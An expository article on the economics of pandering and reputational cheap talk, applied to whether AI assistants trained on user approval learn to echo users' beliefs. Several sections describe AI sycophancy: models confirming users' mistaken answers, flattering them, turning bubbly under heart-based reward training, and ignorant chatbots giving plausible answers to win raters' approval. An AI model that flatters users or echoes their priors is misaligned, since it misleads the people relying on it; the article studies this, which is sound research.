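# Pandering by Uninformed Advisers, and Whether AI Assistants Selected on User Approval Echo the User's Prior

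## An adviser who knows nothing and wants to be chosen

In the economics of advice, pandering means shifting advice toward answers the listener already finds likely, so that she will choose the adviser or think well of him. An adviser who knows nothing is the most tempted to pander, because he can be right only by luck but can often guess what will sound right to her. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm bases their rewards on subjective performance evaluations. AI assistants are in a similar position, because the companies that build them train and select them partly on which answers people prefer.

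Three roles recur in this literature. The chooser hears the advice and picks an adviser, or picks one answer over another. The expert knows the answer. The quack does not know it and still wants the chooser to pick him. (In some versions both advisers know something, and the quack merely knows less.)

### A question with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and exactly one is right. Before hearing any advice, the chooser thinks A is right with probability 0.7, which is her prior. She also has what economists call a private signal, evidence that neither adviser can see and that points to the right answer 80% of the time. Even a small piece of knowledge can provide such a signal. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), which applies the theory to AI systems, gives the example of someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero and can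 therefore catch a fake historian of Rome in a mistake.

The chooser combines her prior with her signal. If the signal points to A, her confidence in A rises from 0.7 to about 0.90. If it points to B, her confidence in B rises from 0.3 to about 0.63. Either way, her best guess is the answer her signal favours, so if she picks the adviser who agrees with her best guess, she picks the one who agrees with her signal.

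Now take the quack. He knows that A is right seven times in ten, but he knows neither the answer to this particular question nor the chooser's signal. If he says A, his answer matches her signal when A is right and the signal is correct, and also when B is right and the signal is mistaken:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

If he says B, the same sum gives

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

So the quack says A. The expert, however, matches the chooser's signal 80% of the time if he tells the truth, whether the truth is A or B, and only 20% of the time if he lies. Her prior therefore gives him no reason to lie, provided she goes by her signal.

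A is also the quack's best guess, since he shares the chooser's prior. He is at fault for presenting as knowledge something she already believed. If she picks him for it, she has learned nothing about the question and has passed over someone who could have told her the answer.

### Talk that costs nothing

The two advisers' statements to her are cheap talk, meaning that they take no money or effort to make and nobody can prove them at the time. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey for non-specialists, explains how such statements can still be informative. In its example, a company called Rayco wants to place Sally in either a demanding job that suits high ability or an undemanding one that suits low ability. Only Sally knows which ability she has. If she would be happy only in the job that fits her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job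 pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even if hers is low, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

In the happy version, Sally's honesty and Rayco's trust form an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing strategy if the other didn't. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful.

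The quack's situation belongs to the literature on reputational cheap talk, in which the adviser wants the chooser to think him well informed and does not care what she decides about the question. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) lists business consultants, managers and politicians among those in this position.

Always saying A is not an equilibrium strategy for the quack, because he gains by switching to B once the chooser expects him to pander. The chooser hears from a truthful expert and a quack without knowing which is which. If the quack always says A, anyone who says B must be the expert. A chooser who understands this should pick the adviser who says B whenever the two disagree, even when her own signal points to A. But then the quack should say B too. He would be chosen every time A is right, because the expert would say A, and half the time when B is right, if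 she tosses a coin between identical answers. If A is right with probability 0.7, his chance of being chosen is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, against 0.35 if he stays with A.

The example does have an equilibrium, in which the quack and the chooser both act partly at random. The quack says A about 90% of the time. When the advisers disagree and the chooser's signal points to B, she picks the one who said B. When they disagree and her signal points to A, she picks the one who said A about 81% of the time. At these rates, the quack is equally likely to be chosen whichever answer he gives. In the second case, the chooser considers the two advisers equally likely to be the expert. Her signal favors the one who said A, but the quack rarely says B, and the two pieces of evidence balance exactly. The expert still does best by telling the truth, and the chooser picks him about 60% of the time, only a little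 better than the 50% she would get by tossing a coin.

The 90% figure also gives a way to measure pandering. An expert who always tells the truth says A 70% of the time, because A is right that often. A quack who wanted only to match how often the expert gives each answer would do the same. The extra 20 percentage points are pandering, and their size depends partly on what kind of evidence the chooser has and how she decides between advisers who seem equally credible. Hörner and Onuchic describe conditions under which the excess vanishes.

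### Pandering, bias, flattery and honest agreement

A single answer rarely reveals whether an adviser is pandering. When the chooser leans toward A and A is right, a panderer and almost every other adviser will say A. Their answers differ when the chooser's leaning or the truth changes. The table shows what each adviser says, assuming for simplicity that the quack always follows the chooser's leaning.

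| Adviser | Chooser leans to A, A is right | Chooser leans to A, B is right | Chooser leans to B, A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | A | B | A |
| Pandering quack | A | A | B |
| Adviser who profits if the chooser acts on A | A | A | A |

The honest expert follows the evidence, so he agrees with the chooser only when she happens to be right. The adviser with a stake in A, typically a salesman on commission, pushes A on everybody, including people who lean the other way, much like Sally when the demanding job pays more. People try to guard against this bias toward a favoured outcome by asking what the adviser stands to gain from the decision. That question doesn't help against a quack, because he gains nothing from the decision itself.

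Flattery is also separate, because it concerns the person or their work and can accompany any answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise by language models, makes the same distinction. It treats agreement as a matter of whether the model adopts the user's position, and praise as a matter of how favourably the model judges that position or its author. An assistant can call a question brilliant and then contradict the user, or agree with a mistake without praising the user.

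Research on AI commonly uses the word sycophancy for an assistant's tendency either to agree with users or to flatter them beyond what the evidence warrants. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. If a user mistakenly believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that calls the user brilliant is showing sycophantic praise, and one that confirms the answer is showing sycophantic agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken one behavior with little effect on the other by intervening on the models' internal activity. Training an assistant to flatter users less therefore does not necessarily make it more likely to disagree with them.

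Vennemeyer and colleagues count agreement as genuine when the user's claim is correct and as sycophantic when it is wrong. Their main experiments include only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. That filter is sensible for their purpose, since it keeps ignorance from being counted as sycophancy, but it also excludes the quack, an ignorant adviser who echoes the chooser. Without the filter, his agreement would often count as genuine even though he knows nothing, because a quack who always says A in the two-answer example is right on 70% of questions. An assistant that agrees out of ignorance has a different fault from one that agrees against what it knows, even if the user reads the same sentence from both.

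### How approval shapes an assistant

A company that builds an AI assistant starts with a language model, a program trained to continue text, and then trains it to give answers that people like. This second stage is called preference training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's textbook of that name (2025) describes in three steps. The company first trains the model to respond to users' questions. It then shows people pairs of answers to the same question, records which they prefer, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not the correct one, because people only pick the better of the answers shown, and both may be wrong.

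Approval can come from ordinary users as well as paid raters. OpenAI said in 2025 that before releasing a new model, it tries the model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they use it. In one update it also used the thumbs ratings as a reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct version at Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none.

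Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users coming back. When hearts made up ten percentage points more of a user's first-day reactions, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Training on hearts therefore introduces a selection pressure that would otherwise act later, when users decide which assistant to keep using. The training mostly changed the assistant's tone, which became more positive and bubbly, and when pushed too far it produced replies that signed off with "Bye! Sending Love!" This change looks more like flattery than pandering. The experiment shows that training on approval can change an assistant's behaviour considerably, but it did not test whether the assistant came to repeat users' beliefs back to them.

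Preference training is also only one part of how companies finish training a model. For mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check, Lambert describes further training that rewards correct results and does not use raters' opinions. Approval matters most for questions that a computer cannot check.

Selection on approval here means that people's preference for certain answers affects how a company trains an assistant, whether the company releases it, or whether users stay with it. Hörner and Onuchic match the roles to this setting. Their expert is a chatbot with access to the source or tool that a question requires, their quack is a chatbot that lacks this access but can still produce a plausible answer, and the chooser is a human rater with some background knowledge. Each chatbot is rewarded when the rater picks it, and neither sets out to deceive anyone.

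Does an assistant that lacks the answer learn to echo what the user already believes, and does an assistant that has the answer lose by contradicting the user? These questions can have different answers. In the two-answer example, a chooser who goes by her best guess rewards the expert for a correct B as often as for a correct A, but only because her signal is good enough to outweigh her prior. If her signal is right 60% of the time instead of 80%, she still thinks A is right with probability of about 0.61 when the signal points to B. She then favours A whatever her evidence shows, and an expert who correctly says B loses to a quack who says A.

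## Why advisers who want a good reputation lean toward the prior

In the older theory of reputational cheap talk, the adviser has a reason to lean toward what the chooser already believed, even though she learns the right answer before judging anybody. The problem is therefore not limited to cases where the chooser's own evidence is too weak to protect an honest expert.

Ottaviani and Sørensen model a single adviser and a listener whom they call the evaluator, because she has no rival adviser to pick and only forms an opinion of this one. He is not ignorant. He has real evidence, but neither of them knows how good it is. Events run in this order:

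1. The adviser and the evaluator start with the same beliefs about the state of the world, x, and about his ability, t.
2. He privately receives a signal, s. The abler he is, the more informative his signal tends to be about x.
3. He sends a message, m, and cannot prove that it matches his signal.
4. The evaluator learns x.
5. She compares m with x and revises her belief about his ability.

Her revised belief is his reputation, and it is all he cares about. Write W(m | x) for the reputation he earns with message m when the state turns out to be x. He has to speak before x comes out, so he averages over the states that his signal makes likely:

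V(m | s) = ∫ W(m | x) q(x | s) dx

Here q(x | s) is the adviser's belief about the state after seeing the signal. Honesty is an equilibrium if the adviser can never gain by misreporting his signal to an evaluator who takes every message at face value.

### Why honesty fails

Suppose an analyst forecasts how far next year's inflation will be from its usual rate. The prior centres on 0. The prior and his signal both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are equally precise, so they deserve equal weight. If his signal is 2, his honest forecast is 1, halfway between 0 and the signal.

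An evaluator who expects honesty can undo the averaging. She infers a signal of 2 from a forecast of 1. When the inflation figure arrives, she compares it with 2, because a good analyst's signals are close to the truth. But the analyst expects inflation of 1 and would rather she compare the outcome with that, so he publishes a forecast of 0.5 to make her infer a signal of 1. Ottaviani and Sørensen derive this as his best lie under some additional assumptions.

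If the prior and the signal each have a variance of 1, moving the published forecast toward the prior reduces the average squared gap between the forecaster's claimed signal and the truth from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes him look better informed. But it also raises the average squared error of the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75.

Advisers have a similar incentive to lean toward the prior outside the normal case. Ottaviani and Sørensen call a signal neutral if it leaves the adviser's belief about the state unchanged from the prior. In a class of models where a signal by itself reveals nothing about ability, they prove that an adviser facing a trusting evaluator does best to report a signal strictly between the neutral one and his true one. Their argument, which also appears in a 1999 version of the paper, compares an adviser who has a strong positive signal with a colleague who honestly reports a weaker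 positive one. A high state improves the reputation of anyone who has reported the weaker signal. The adviser with the strong signal thinks a high state more likely than his colleague does, so he expects a better reputation from reporting the weaker signal. If both were honest, they would expect equal reputations, because neither signal reveals anything about ability. The adviser with the strong signal therefore gains by understating it.

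The direction of the lie depends on those conditions, but honesty fails much more generally. Ottaviani and Sørensen's first theorem concerns signals that vary continuously and, together with the state, reveal something about the adviser's ability. For almost every prior and almost every way of valuing reputation, honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium over even a narrow range of such signals. Honesty would require that reporting the true signal be best for the adviser's reputation at every point in the range, and a slight change in the prior is enough to break this condition. In their extension to an adviser who also cares about accuracy, any weight on reputation, however small, still rules out complete honesty.

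An adviser who wants a good reputation can still be honest if the prior favours no state over any other and his signal errs symmetrically around the truth, because he then has nothing to lean toward. He can also be honest if the possible states form a continuum and his signal is either exactly right or pure noise. For example, his instrument might give the weight of a meteorite as 3.7142 kilograms. He doesn't know whether the instrument works, but the reading has some chance of being exactly right. The prior gives every single number a probability of zero, so he has no reason to report a different one.

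Honesty remains an equilibrium here even if the adviser knows that his instrument is broken, since no other number would serve him better than the useless reading. An adviser who knows either everything or nothing is close to Hörner and Onuchic's expert and quack. But this exception depends on there being a continuum of possible answers. When the list is short, each answer has a real chance of being right, and some are more likely than others.

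### What a wary evaluator learns

The analyst's lie works only if the evaluator believes him. If she expects him to halve his signal, she will double his claim, and he will have a reason to shade it again. In equilibrium he does not fool her, but she learns less than he knows. In the version that Ottaviani and Sørensen solve fully, the adviser can convey at most whether his evidence is high or low, not how strong it is.

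Often the adviser cannot convey even that. In this model, when there are only two possible states, no adviser can speak credibly once the prior on one of them exceeds two thirds, however good his reputation. For an adviser of middling reputation, the limit is about 0.507. These limits are so tight partly because many of the signals in the model are weak. Nobody benefits from the silence, including the adviser. If each increase in reputation is worth the same to him regardless of his current reputation, his expected reward before he sees his signal is the same in every equilibrium, informative or not.

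One adviser's report can create the prior that leads another adviser to disregard his own evidence. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein described managers who ignore their own information and copy a colleague's decision to protect their reputations. They assumed that able managers tend to see the same things, so agreeing with a colleague looks like ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding can occur without this assumption. In their example, the evaluator begins with even odds, and the first adviser's honest "high" raises the probability of the high state to 0.625. This is above the limit of 0.507, so the second adviser says "high" regardless of his own evidence.

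### An adviser who is right most of the time

The two-answer example shows how strong an adviser's evidence has to be before he will contradict the prior. Answer A has a prior probability of 0.7 of being right, but the adviser's signal points to B. The evaluator expects honesty and will learn the right answer. A correct answer therefore earns the adviser the same reputation whether it is A or B, so he should name the one he thinks more likely.

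The arithmetic is the same as for the chooser's own signal. Suppose the prior gives A a 70% chance and the adviser's signal points to B. If he expects his signals to be right 60% of the time, A is still more likely and he says A. If he expects them to be right 80% of the time, B is more likely and he says B. The two answers are equally likely at 70%. Below that accuracy, he withholds the only thing he knows that the evaluator doesn't. A is the better bet in that case, but she already knew that, and his signal might have been useful alongside other evidence.

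Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this logic in a laboratory with 94 participants. The reporter saw the coloured shell of a ball, and the evaluator later saw its core. In one urn, every ball's shell matched its core, and in the other, the two colours were unrelated. The two urns were equally likely, so the shell matched the core 75% of the time. The evaluator estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn, and the reporter's pay rose with that estimate. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but those who saw an orange one could lie.

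The core was more likely to be blue, with a prior probability of 0.6 in some rounds and 0.8 in others. Honesty can be an equilibrium only when this prior is at most 0.75, the average accuracy of the shell. Reporters planned to tell the truth 49% of the time when the prior was 0.6 and 37% of the time when it was 0.8, a modest drop in the direction the theory predicts. About 30% of reporters told the truth regardless of the prior, which Meloso and colleagues attribute to a dislike of lying, and another 41% mostly lied at both priors.

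Lying at a prior of 0.6 need not be a mistake. If the evaluator expects the reporter always to say blue, she ignores the report and leaves his reputation at the initial 50%. Admitting to an orange shell would lower it to 44% on average, because he could turn out to be wrong. Pandering can therefore sustain itself. In the earlier example, the quack had a reason to switch to B once the chooser expected A from him, because the truthful expert made B credible. There is no such expert here. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with computers that treated every report as honest, reporters learned to be honest at the prior of 0.6.

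The human evaluators had trouble accounting for lying. Lying was more common when the prior was 0.8 than when it was 0.6, so a blue report should have been less informative. Yet the evaluators rewarded its accuracy more. At 0.8, their average estimate was 56% after a blue report that proved right and 30% after one that proved wrong, compared with 54% and 35% at 0.6.

### Judging without the answer

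An evaluator who never learns the right answer gets even less from the adviser. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an adviser who cares only about his reputation then gives her no information unless the prior is evenly balanced, because if one message made him look more capable than another, he would send it regardless of what he had seen.

A reader can have good reason to trust a source more when it agrees with her. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) explains why for news outlets. Suppose half of all outlets are excellent and always right, the other half are ordinary and right 60% of the time, and a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that A is true rather than B. If the outlets report honestly, she should expect excellent ones to say A 70% of the time and ordinary ones 54% of the time. When an outlet says A, the probability that it is excellent therefore rises from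 50% to about 56%. When it says B, that probability falls to about 39%. She is right to update this way on the evidence she has, but doing so gives ordinary outlets a reason to slant their reports toward what readers expect.

If the reader later learns the truth, she no longer favors an outlet just for answering A. She puts the chance that the outlet is excellent at 62.5% if its answer was right and at zero if it was wrong, whichever answer it gave. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less slant where readers get good feedback about what happened.

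In Prendergast's theory of yes-men, a boss wants a worker to investigate some quantity and has to pay him in a way that rewards effort. She doesn't know the true value and has no prospect of learning it, but she can pay him according to how close his report comes to her own private estimate. This works well if he knows nothing about her estimate. Because she is estimating the same quantity, his best prediction of her estimate is his best estimate of the truth, and harder work improves both.

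Now suppose his research points to 10, but he has heard that she thinks the answer is about 4. His best prediction of her estimate lies between the two, and the more reliable the rumour, the closer it is to 4. If he knows her number for certain, he reports 4, and she is paying him to repeat her own opinion. He leans toward her private view, whereas Ottaviani and Sørensen's analyst leans toward a prior that everyone shares. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that the worker stays honest, although a later version of the contract avoids the problem by having him report his own evidence as well.

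Robin Hanson, in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that a boss who pays by agreement should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, yet the bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain. He suggests that these bosses have bosses too, who may take a subordinate's disagreement as a sign that the middle manager is incompetent. If so, yes-men conform partly because their bosses want to hear agreement, which the effort problem alone doesn't explain.

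### Advisers who contradict the prior

A concern for reputation can also push people away from the prior. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who makes investment decisions over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on he exaggerates his own information, but later he changes his investments too little when new information arrives. Levy, in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found that decision makers with career concerns contradict the prior and other people's recommendations too often. Levy reached a similar result in an earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (2000), without any contest for jobs or wages, so rivalry does not drive it.

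The most important assumption is whether the adviser knows his own ability. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) presents a model in which managers herd if they have no private knowledge of their own ability and do the opposite if they have enough of it.

In the two-answer example, suppose one adviser in five is always right and the other four are right 60% of the time, for an average accuracy of 68%. If no adviser knows which kind he is, they all say A whatever signals they receive, because that average is below the 70% accuracy an adviser needs to say B.

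Now suppose each adviser knows whether he is infallible. The infallible ones report the truth. If the others always said A, the evaluator would conclude that anyone who correctly said B was infallible, so a fallible adviser would be tempted to say B. In equilibrium, a fallible adviser whose signal points to B says B about 65% of the time, even though he thinks A is right with probability 0.61. He accepts the worse odds because the evaluator would give him a 39% chance of being infallible after a correct B, compared with 25% after a correct A.

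This adviser goes against his own best guess, which economists call anti-herding. Over all his signals, however, he says A about 70% of the time, almost exactly as often as A is right. He therefore does not pander by the measure used for the quack, which is how much more often an adviser says A than A is right. An observer who counted his answers without knowing his beliefs would miss the anti-herding.

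In *Reputational cheap talk*, the published version of their theory, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) report that even experts who know their own ability can credibly communicate only part of what they know. But this self-knowledge does guarantee that some information gets through, however strongly the prior favors one answer. Only the most confident advisers contradict a very strong prior, so the evaluator thinks well of those who do, even if they turn out to be wrong.

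As Ottaviani and Sørensen point out, Prendergast and Stole's result also depends on other assumptions. The manager makes the investment himself and cares about its return, and the market judges him before the outcome is known. A bad decision costs him money, which limits how far he will exaggerate, whereas an adviser who only talks bears no such loss.

There is some field evidence of anti-herding. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* uses an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that controls what participants hear about the consensus. It finds a significant tendency for firms to move away from the consensus. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reputation always produces conformity, though firms answering a survey may have little reputation at stake.

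### Informed advisers who pander

Advisers can also pander when they know the value of every option and have no reputation to protect, as in *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2010). In a typical case, an economics department recommends a job candidate to its dean. The department and the dean agree about which candidate is better, but the dean could also hire nobody or hire someone in another department, and the department gains nothing from either choice.

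In the paper's numerical example, one candidate looks better on paper. Her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/3 to 4/3, and her rival's anywhere from 0 to 1. If the department always recommended the better candidate, the dean would expect a value of 0.91 when it recommended the first candidate and 0.78 when it recommended her rival. As long as the alternative use of the money is worth less than 0.78, the dean accepts either recommendation and the department can be honest.

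Suppose the alternative is worth 0.80. An honest recommendation of the second candidate would no longer persuade the dean. In equilibrium, she always accepts a recommendation of the first candidate but accepts a recommendation of the second only five times in six. The department therefore recommends the second only when his value is more than 1.2 times that of the first. When he is better by less than that, it recommends the first, although both sides would be better off with the second. If the alternative is worth 0.86 or more, the dean hires neither.

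Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, ran a simplified advice game with 80 students. Advisers earned the same amount whichever of two projects the client chose, and nothing if she chose a third. When one project was known to be worth more to the client if it turned out to be the good one, advisers recommended it significantly more often than the other. Clients seem to have expected this, since they discounted the recommendation. Better information would not remove this bias, because the adviser already knows which project is better.

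### Adding a rival

In the reputational models above, the adviser cares what an evaluator thinks of him but doesn't compete with other advisers. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that adding competition often doesn't change how he behaves. In their model, several advisers with independent errors speak at once, and each cares how his ability compares with the others'. Each behaves as he would alone, provided that he values his standing as an average over everyone's possible abilities. This is because what he says affects only the evaluator's opinion of him, and he expects her opinion of the others to stay the same on average.

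As Ottaviani and Sørensen note, that proviso excludes a contest in which the adviser who seems most able gets the whole reward. Someone who picks one of two advisers is running such a contest, and her choice changes what an adviser can gain by agreeing with her.

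## Choosing between an expert and a quack

In the main model of Hörner and Onuchic, the chooser has to pick one of two advisers, and each adviser wants only to be picked. She therefore has to decide whom to reward when both seem equally credible, which Ottaviani and Sørensen's evaluator does not. If she breaks such ties in the right way, the expert can tell the truth and the quack has no reason to pander.

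### The game

Suppose two advisers offer to date an old house. Everyone knows that it was built between 1800 and 1900, and every date in that range is equally likely. The expert has seen the deeds and knows the exact date, while the quack has seen nothing. The person choosing between them has estimated the date from the style of the house. Her estimate can be up to 25 years too early or too late, and every error in that range is equally likely.

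1. Each adviser names a date without hearing the other.
2. The chooser compares the two dates with her own estimate, which neither adviser knows.
3. She picks one adviser. She wins if he is the expert, and he wins either way.

The advisers know which of them is the expert. The chooser begins by thinking that each is equally likely to be.

Hörner and Onuchic put the possible answers on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1850 is 0 and 1900 is 1. They call the largest possible error in the chooser's signal ε̄, written here as e. A largest possible error of 25 years gives e = 1/2.

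A date is plausible if it lies within 25 years of the chooser's estimate. If she estimates 1870 from the style, every date from 1845 to 1895 is plausible. The true date is always plausible, because her estimate is never off by more than 25 years. So if she expects the expert to be honest and only one of the two dates is plausible, she knows who the expert is. If both are plausible, her estimate doesn't help her choose, even if one date is 2 years from it and the other is 20.

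### A coin toss rewards the middle

Suppose the expert tells the truth, and the chooser tosses a coin whenever she finds both dates plausible. The quack then wins only if she finds his date plausible and he wins the toss, so he wants to name the date she is most likely to find plausible.

That date is 1850, even though the house is no more likely to date from 1850 than from 1900. If he says 1900, his answer looks plausible only if her estimate is 1875 or later. The chance of that is zero if the house dates from 1850 or earlier, and rises to 50% if it dates from 1875 and 100% if it dates from 1900, so it averages 50% over the later half of the century and 25% over the whole century.

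If he says 1850, true dates on both sides can help him. The chance that 1850 looks plausible rises steadily from zero to certainty as the true date moves from 1800 to 1850, then falls back to zero by 1900. It averages 50%. For a guess at position m on the scale from −1 to 1, the general formula is

P(plausible) = 0.5 − m²/4

The coin toss halves these figures, so the quack wins 25% of the time if he says 1850 and 12.5% if he says 1900. He should always say 1850. This is pandering, even though the chooser has no favourite date. Hörner and Onuchic call an answer near the edge of the range extreme. It is unexpected in the sense that it is less likely to look plausible to her once she has formed her estimate.

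The coin toss distorts only what the quack says, because the expert does best by telling the truth. The truth is always plausible, so the expert wins outright if the quack's date is implausible and wins half the time if it is plausible. No other date would give him a better chance.

Hörner and Onuchic use this case to explain why their result differs from Ottaviani and Sørensen's. If an adviser's reward is the chooser's belief in his expertise, two equally credible advisers must receive equal rewards, as they would on average from a coin toss. That assumption suits advisers who value esteem for its own sake. An employer filling one job has more discretion, because she can choose either of two equally credible candidates without hiring anyone she considers worse.

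### What happens when quacks crowd the middle

As in the two-answer example, always giving the safe answer stops working for a quack once the chooser expects it. If one adviser says 1850, the other says 1868, and both answers fit her estimate, she should pick the one who said 1868, because an adviser who says 1850 is now more likely to be a quack.

Even with a less crude strategy, the quack does better by leaving the middle once the chooser expects him to stay near it. Suppose he picks a date at random from 1825 to 1875, and the chooser expects this. If both advisers' dates are plausible but only one lies inside that range, she knows the other came from the expert. If both lie inside, the advisers are equally credible and she tosses a coin. The quack's best date inside the range is still 1850, but it now wins only 18.75% of the time, because he loses whenever the true date lies outside. If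 he switches to a date just after 1875, he wins at least 25% of the time, because she takes him for the expert whenever his date is plausible and the true date is inside the range.

Restricting himself also costs the quack on average. Hörner and Onuchic derive what he can expect when he spreads his guesses evenly between −m and m and the chooser knows it. For any m of at least e, he wins with probability

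e/2 − e²/(6m)

This is 0.167 at m = 1/2 (1825 to 1875) and 0.208 at m = 1 (the whole century). If the chooser understands the quack's habits, the quack does best by using the full range.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows where the pressure stops. Suppose the two advisers name dates a and b, and both are plausible. Write g for how often the truth falls near a given date, and q for how often the quack names it. The odds that the adviser who said a is the expert are then

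g(a) q(b) : g(b) q(a)

Her estimate does not affect these odds, because it is equally likely under any plausible date. If the quack's answers overstate the frequency of b more than that of a, the odds favour the adviser who said a. If q and g are the same everywhere, the two sides are equal and she cannot tell the advisers apart, whichever dates she hears. This happens when the quack draws his guess at random from all the dates between 1800 and 1900. His answers then match the prior, so over many houses he names each part of the century as often as an honest expert would.

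But if the odds are even, she could choose by tossing a coin, and the quack would then go back to naming only 1850. He needs some reason to name the other dates as well.

### A tie-break rule that pays for unexpected answers

A tie occurs when both dates are plausible and the advisers are equally credible. In a tie, the chooser can favour one kind of answer without lowering her chance of picking the expert. If she favours the more unexpected date by the right amount, she removes the quack's preference for dates in the middle.

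The right amount follows from how often ties occur. When the quack's guesses copy the prior, the average of 0.5 − m²/4 over the whole range is

0.5 − 1/12 = 0.417

Ties therefore occur 41.7% of the time. However she breaks them, she picks the quack in half of them, so the quack wins with probability 0.208. With signals of other widths, this probability is e/2 − e²/6.

For the quack to be indifferent between all dates, each has to win with that same probability:

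P(plausible) × P(wins the tie) = 0.208

A guess of 1900, the edge date, is plausible 25% of the time, so it must win 0.208 / 0.25 = 83.3% of its ties. A guess of 1850, the middle date, is plausible 50% of the time, so it must win only 41.7%.

These are averages over the dates that a rival might name, and many detailed rules produce them. Hörner and Onuchic work out one in which only the more unexpected of the two dates matters. In a tie, the adviser who named it wins with a probability that rises with its distance from 1850. With e = 1/2, the probability is 50% at 1850 itself, 62.7% at 1825 or 1875, and 83.3% at 1800 or 1900. On the outer half of the scale, where m is at least 1/2 and angles are in radians, the rule is

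1 − (1/6) exp(1 − m) [sin(1 − m) + cos(1 − m)]

The rule is built from the edge inward. The date 1900 has to win 83.3% of its ties, so a slightly less extreme date such as 1895 usually loses ties to dates closer to the edge. To make up for those losses, it has to win more often against dates nearer the middle. The same reasoning applies to 1890, and so on down to 1850, so the bonus rises smoothly across the whole range rather than applying only to a few dates at the ends.

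A second rule depends only on the less unexpected of the two dates. The adviser who named it wins with a probability that starts at 41.7% when the date is 1850 and declines for dates further out. The probability declines because the other adviser's answer is always still more unexpected, not because the rule penalizes dates further out.

Both rules share an odd feature. If the advisers name 1899 and 1900, two almost identical answers, the chooser may still strongly favour the later one. For the widest signal in the model, e = 1, Hörner and Onuchic give a rule without this jump. If the less unexpected answer is at distance a from the centre and the more unexpected one at distance b, the latter wins with probability

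1/2 + (b² − a²) / (4(2 − b))

Two answers at nearly the same distance from the centre then have nearly equal chances of winning, while an answer at the edge beats one at the centre 75% of the time. They did not find such a general formula for other signal widths.

Making the tie-break rule part of the answer has a precedent in game theory. Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, proposed treating how a game resolves indeterminacies such as ties as part of its solution instead of fixing it in advance. For example, suppose two shops compete on price. Supplying an item costs one shop £1 and the other £2, and customers go wherever it is cheaper. If customers split evenly when the prices are equal, the low-cost shop wants to charge just under £2, but there is no highest price below £2, so it has no best choice. If tied customers all go to the low-cost shop,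 it charges £2 and the problem disappears.

Simon and Zame prove that, in their framework, there is always some sharing rule under which an equilibrium exists. None of the known existence theorems covers the contest between Hörner and Onuchic's chooser and quack, so Hörner and Onuchic proved that the equilibrium exists by working out a rule explicitly.

The tie-break rule never requires the chooser to pick an adviser whom she considers less likely to be the expert, but she has no positive reason to favour unexpected answers by exactly the required amount. Nor does the quack have a reason to copy the prior exactly, since every date serves him equally well. If she drifts toward tossing coins for long, however, he will give dates nearer the middle of the prior, and she will again have a good reason to favour unexpected answers. The theorem establishes that each strategy is a best response to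 the other. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real people would arrive at these strategies.

A chooser who never adjusts loses little. If she keeps tossing coins while the quack always says 1850, she still picks the expert 75% of the time, compared with 79.2% in equilibrium.

### Why the expert does not exaggerate

A bonus for unexpected answers might seem to give the expert a reason to exaggerate. If the house dates from 1850, he could say 1875 and hope to do better in ties.

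With e = 1/2, this lie lowers the liar's chance of winning. The chooser's estimate will fall between 1825 and 1875, and a claim of 1875 fits it only if the estimate is 1850 or later, which happens half the time. Under the rule based on the more unexpected date, the liar wins about 39% of the time if the chooser rejects him whenever neither date is plausible, and about 64% if she always picks him in that situation. He would win 70.8% of the time by telling the truth.

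Hörner and Onuchic prove that the expert's only best answer is the true date, whatever it is. Their argument compares him with the quack, who gains nothing on balance by swapping one date for another under the tie-break rule. When the quack's original date is implausible, a swap cannot hurt him, because he would lose anyway. So when his original date is plausible, a swap cannot help him on average, or he would gain overall.

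An expert who lies also swaps one date for another, but his original date is the truth, which is never implausible. If the quack's date is implausible, the expert is certain to win by being honest. A lie could help only in a tie, and ties look the same to the chooser whichever of the two dates is true. The expert's swap therefore does no better in a tie than the quack's, so it cannot help him on average. The bonus is just large enough to cancel the quack's higher risk of being caught with an unexpected guess, and an expert who exaggerates takes on a risk he could have avoided by being honest.

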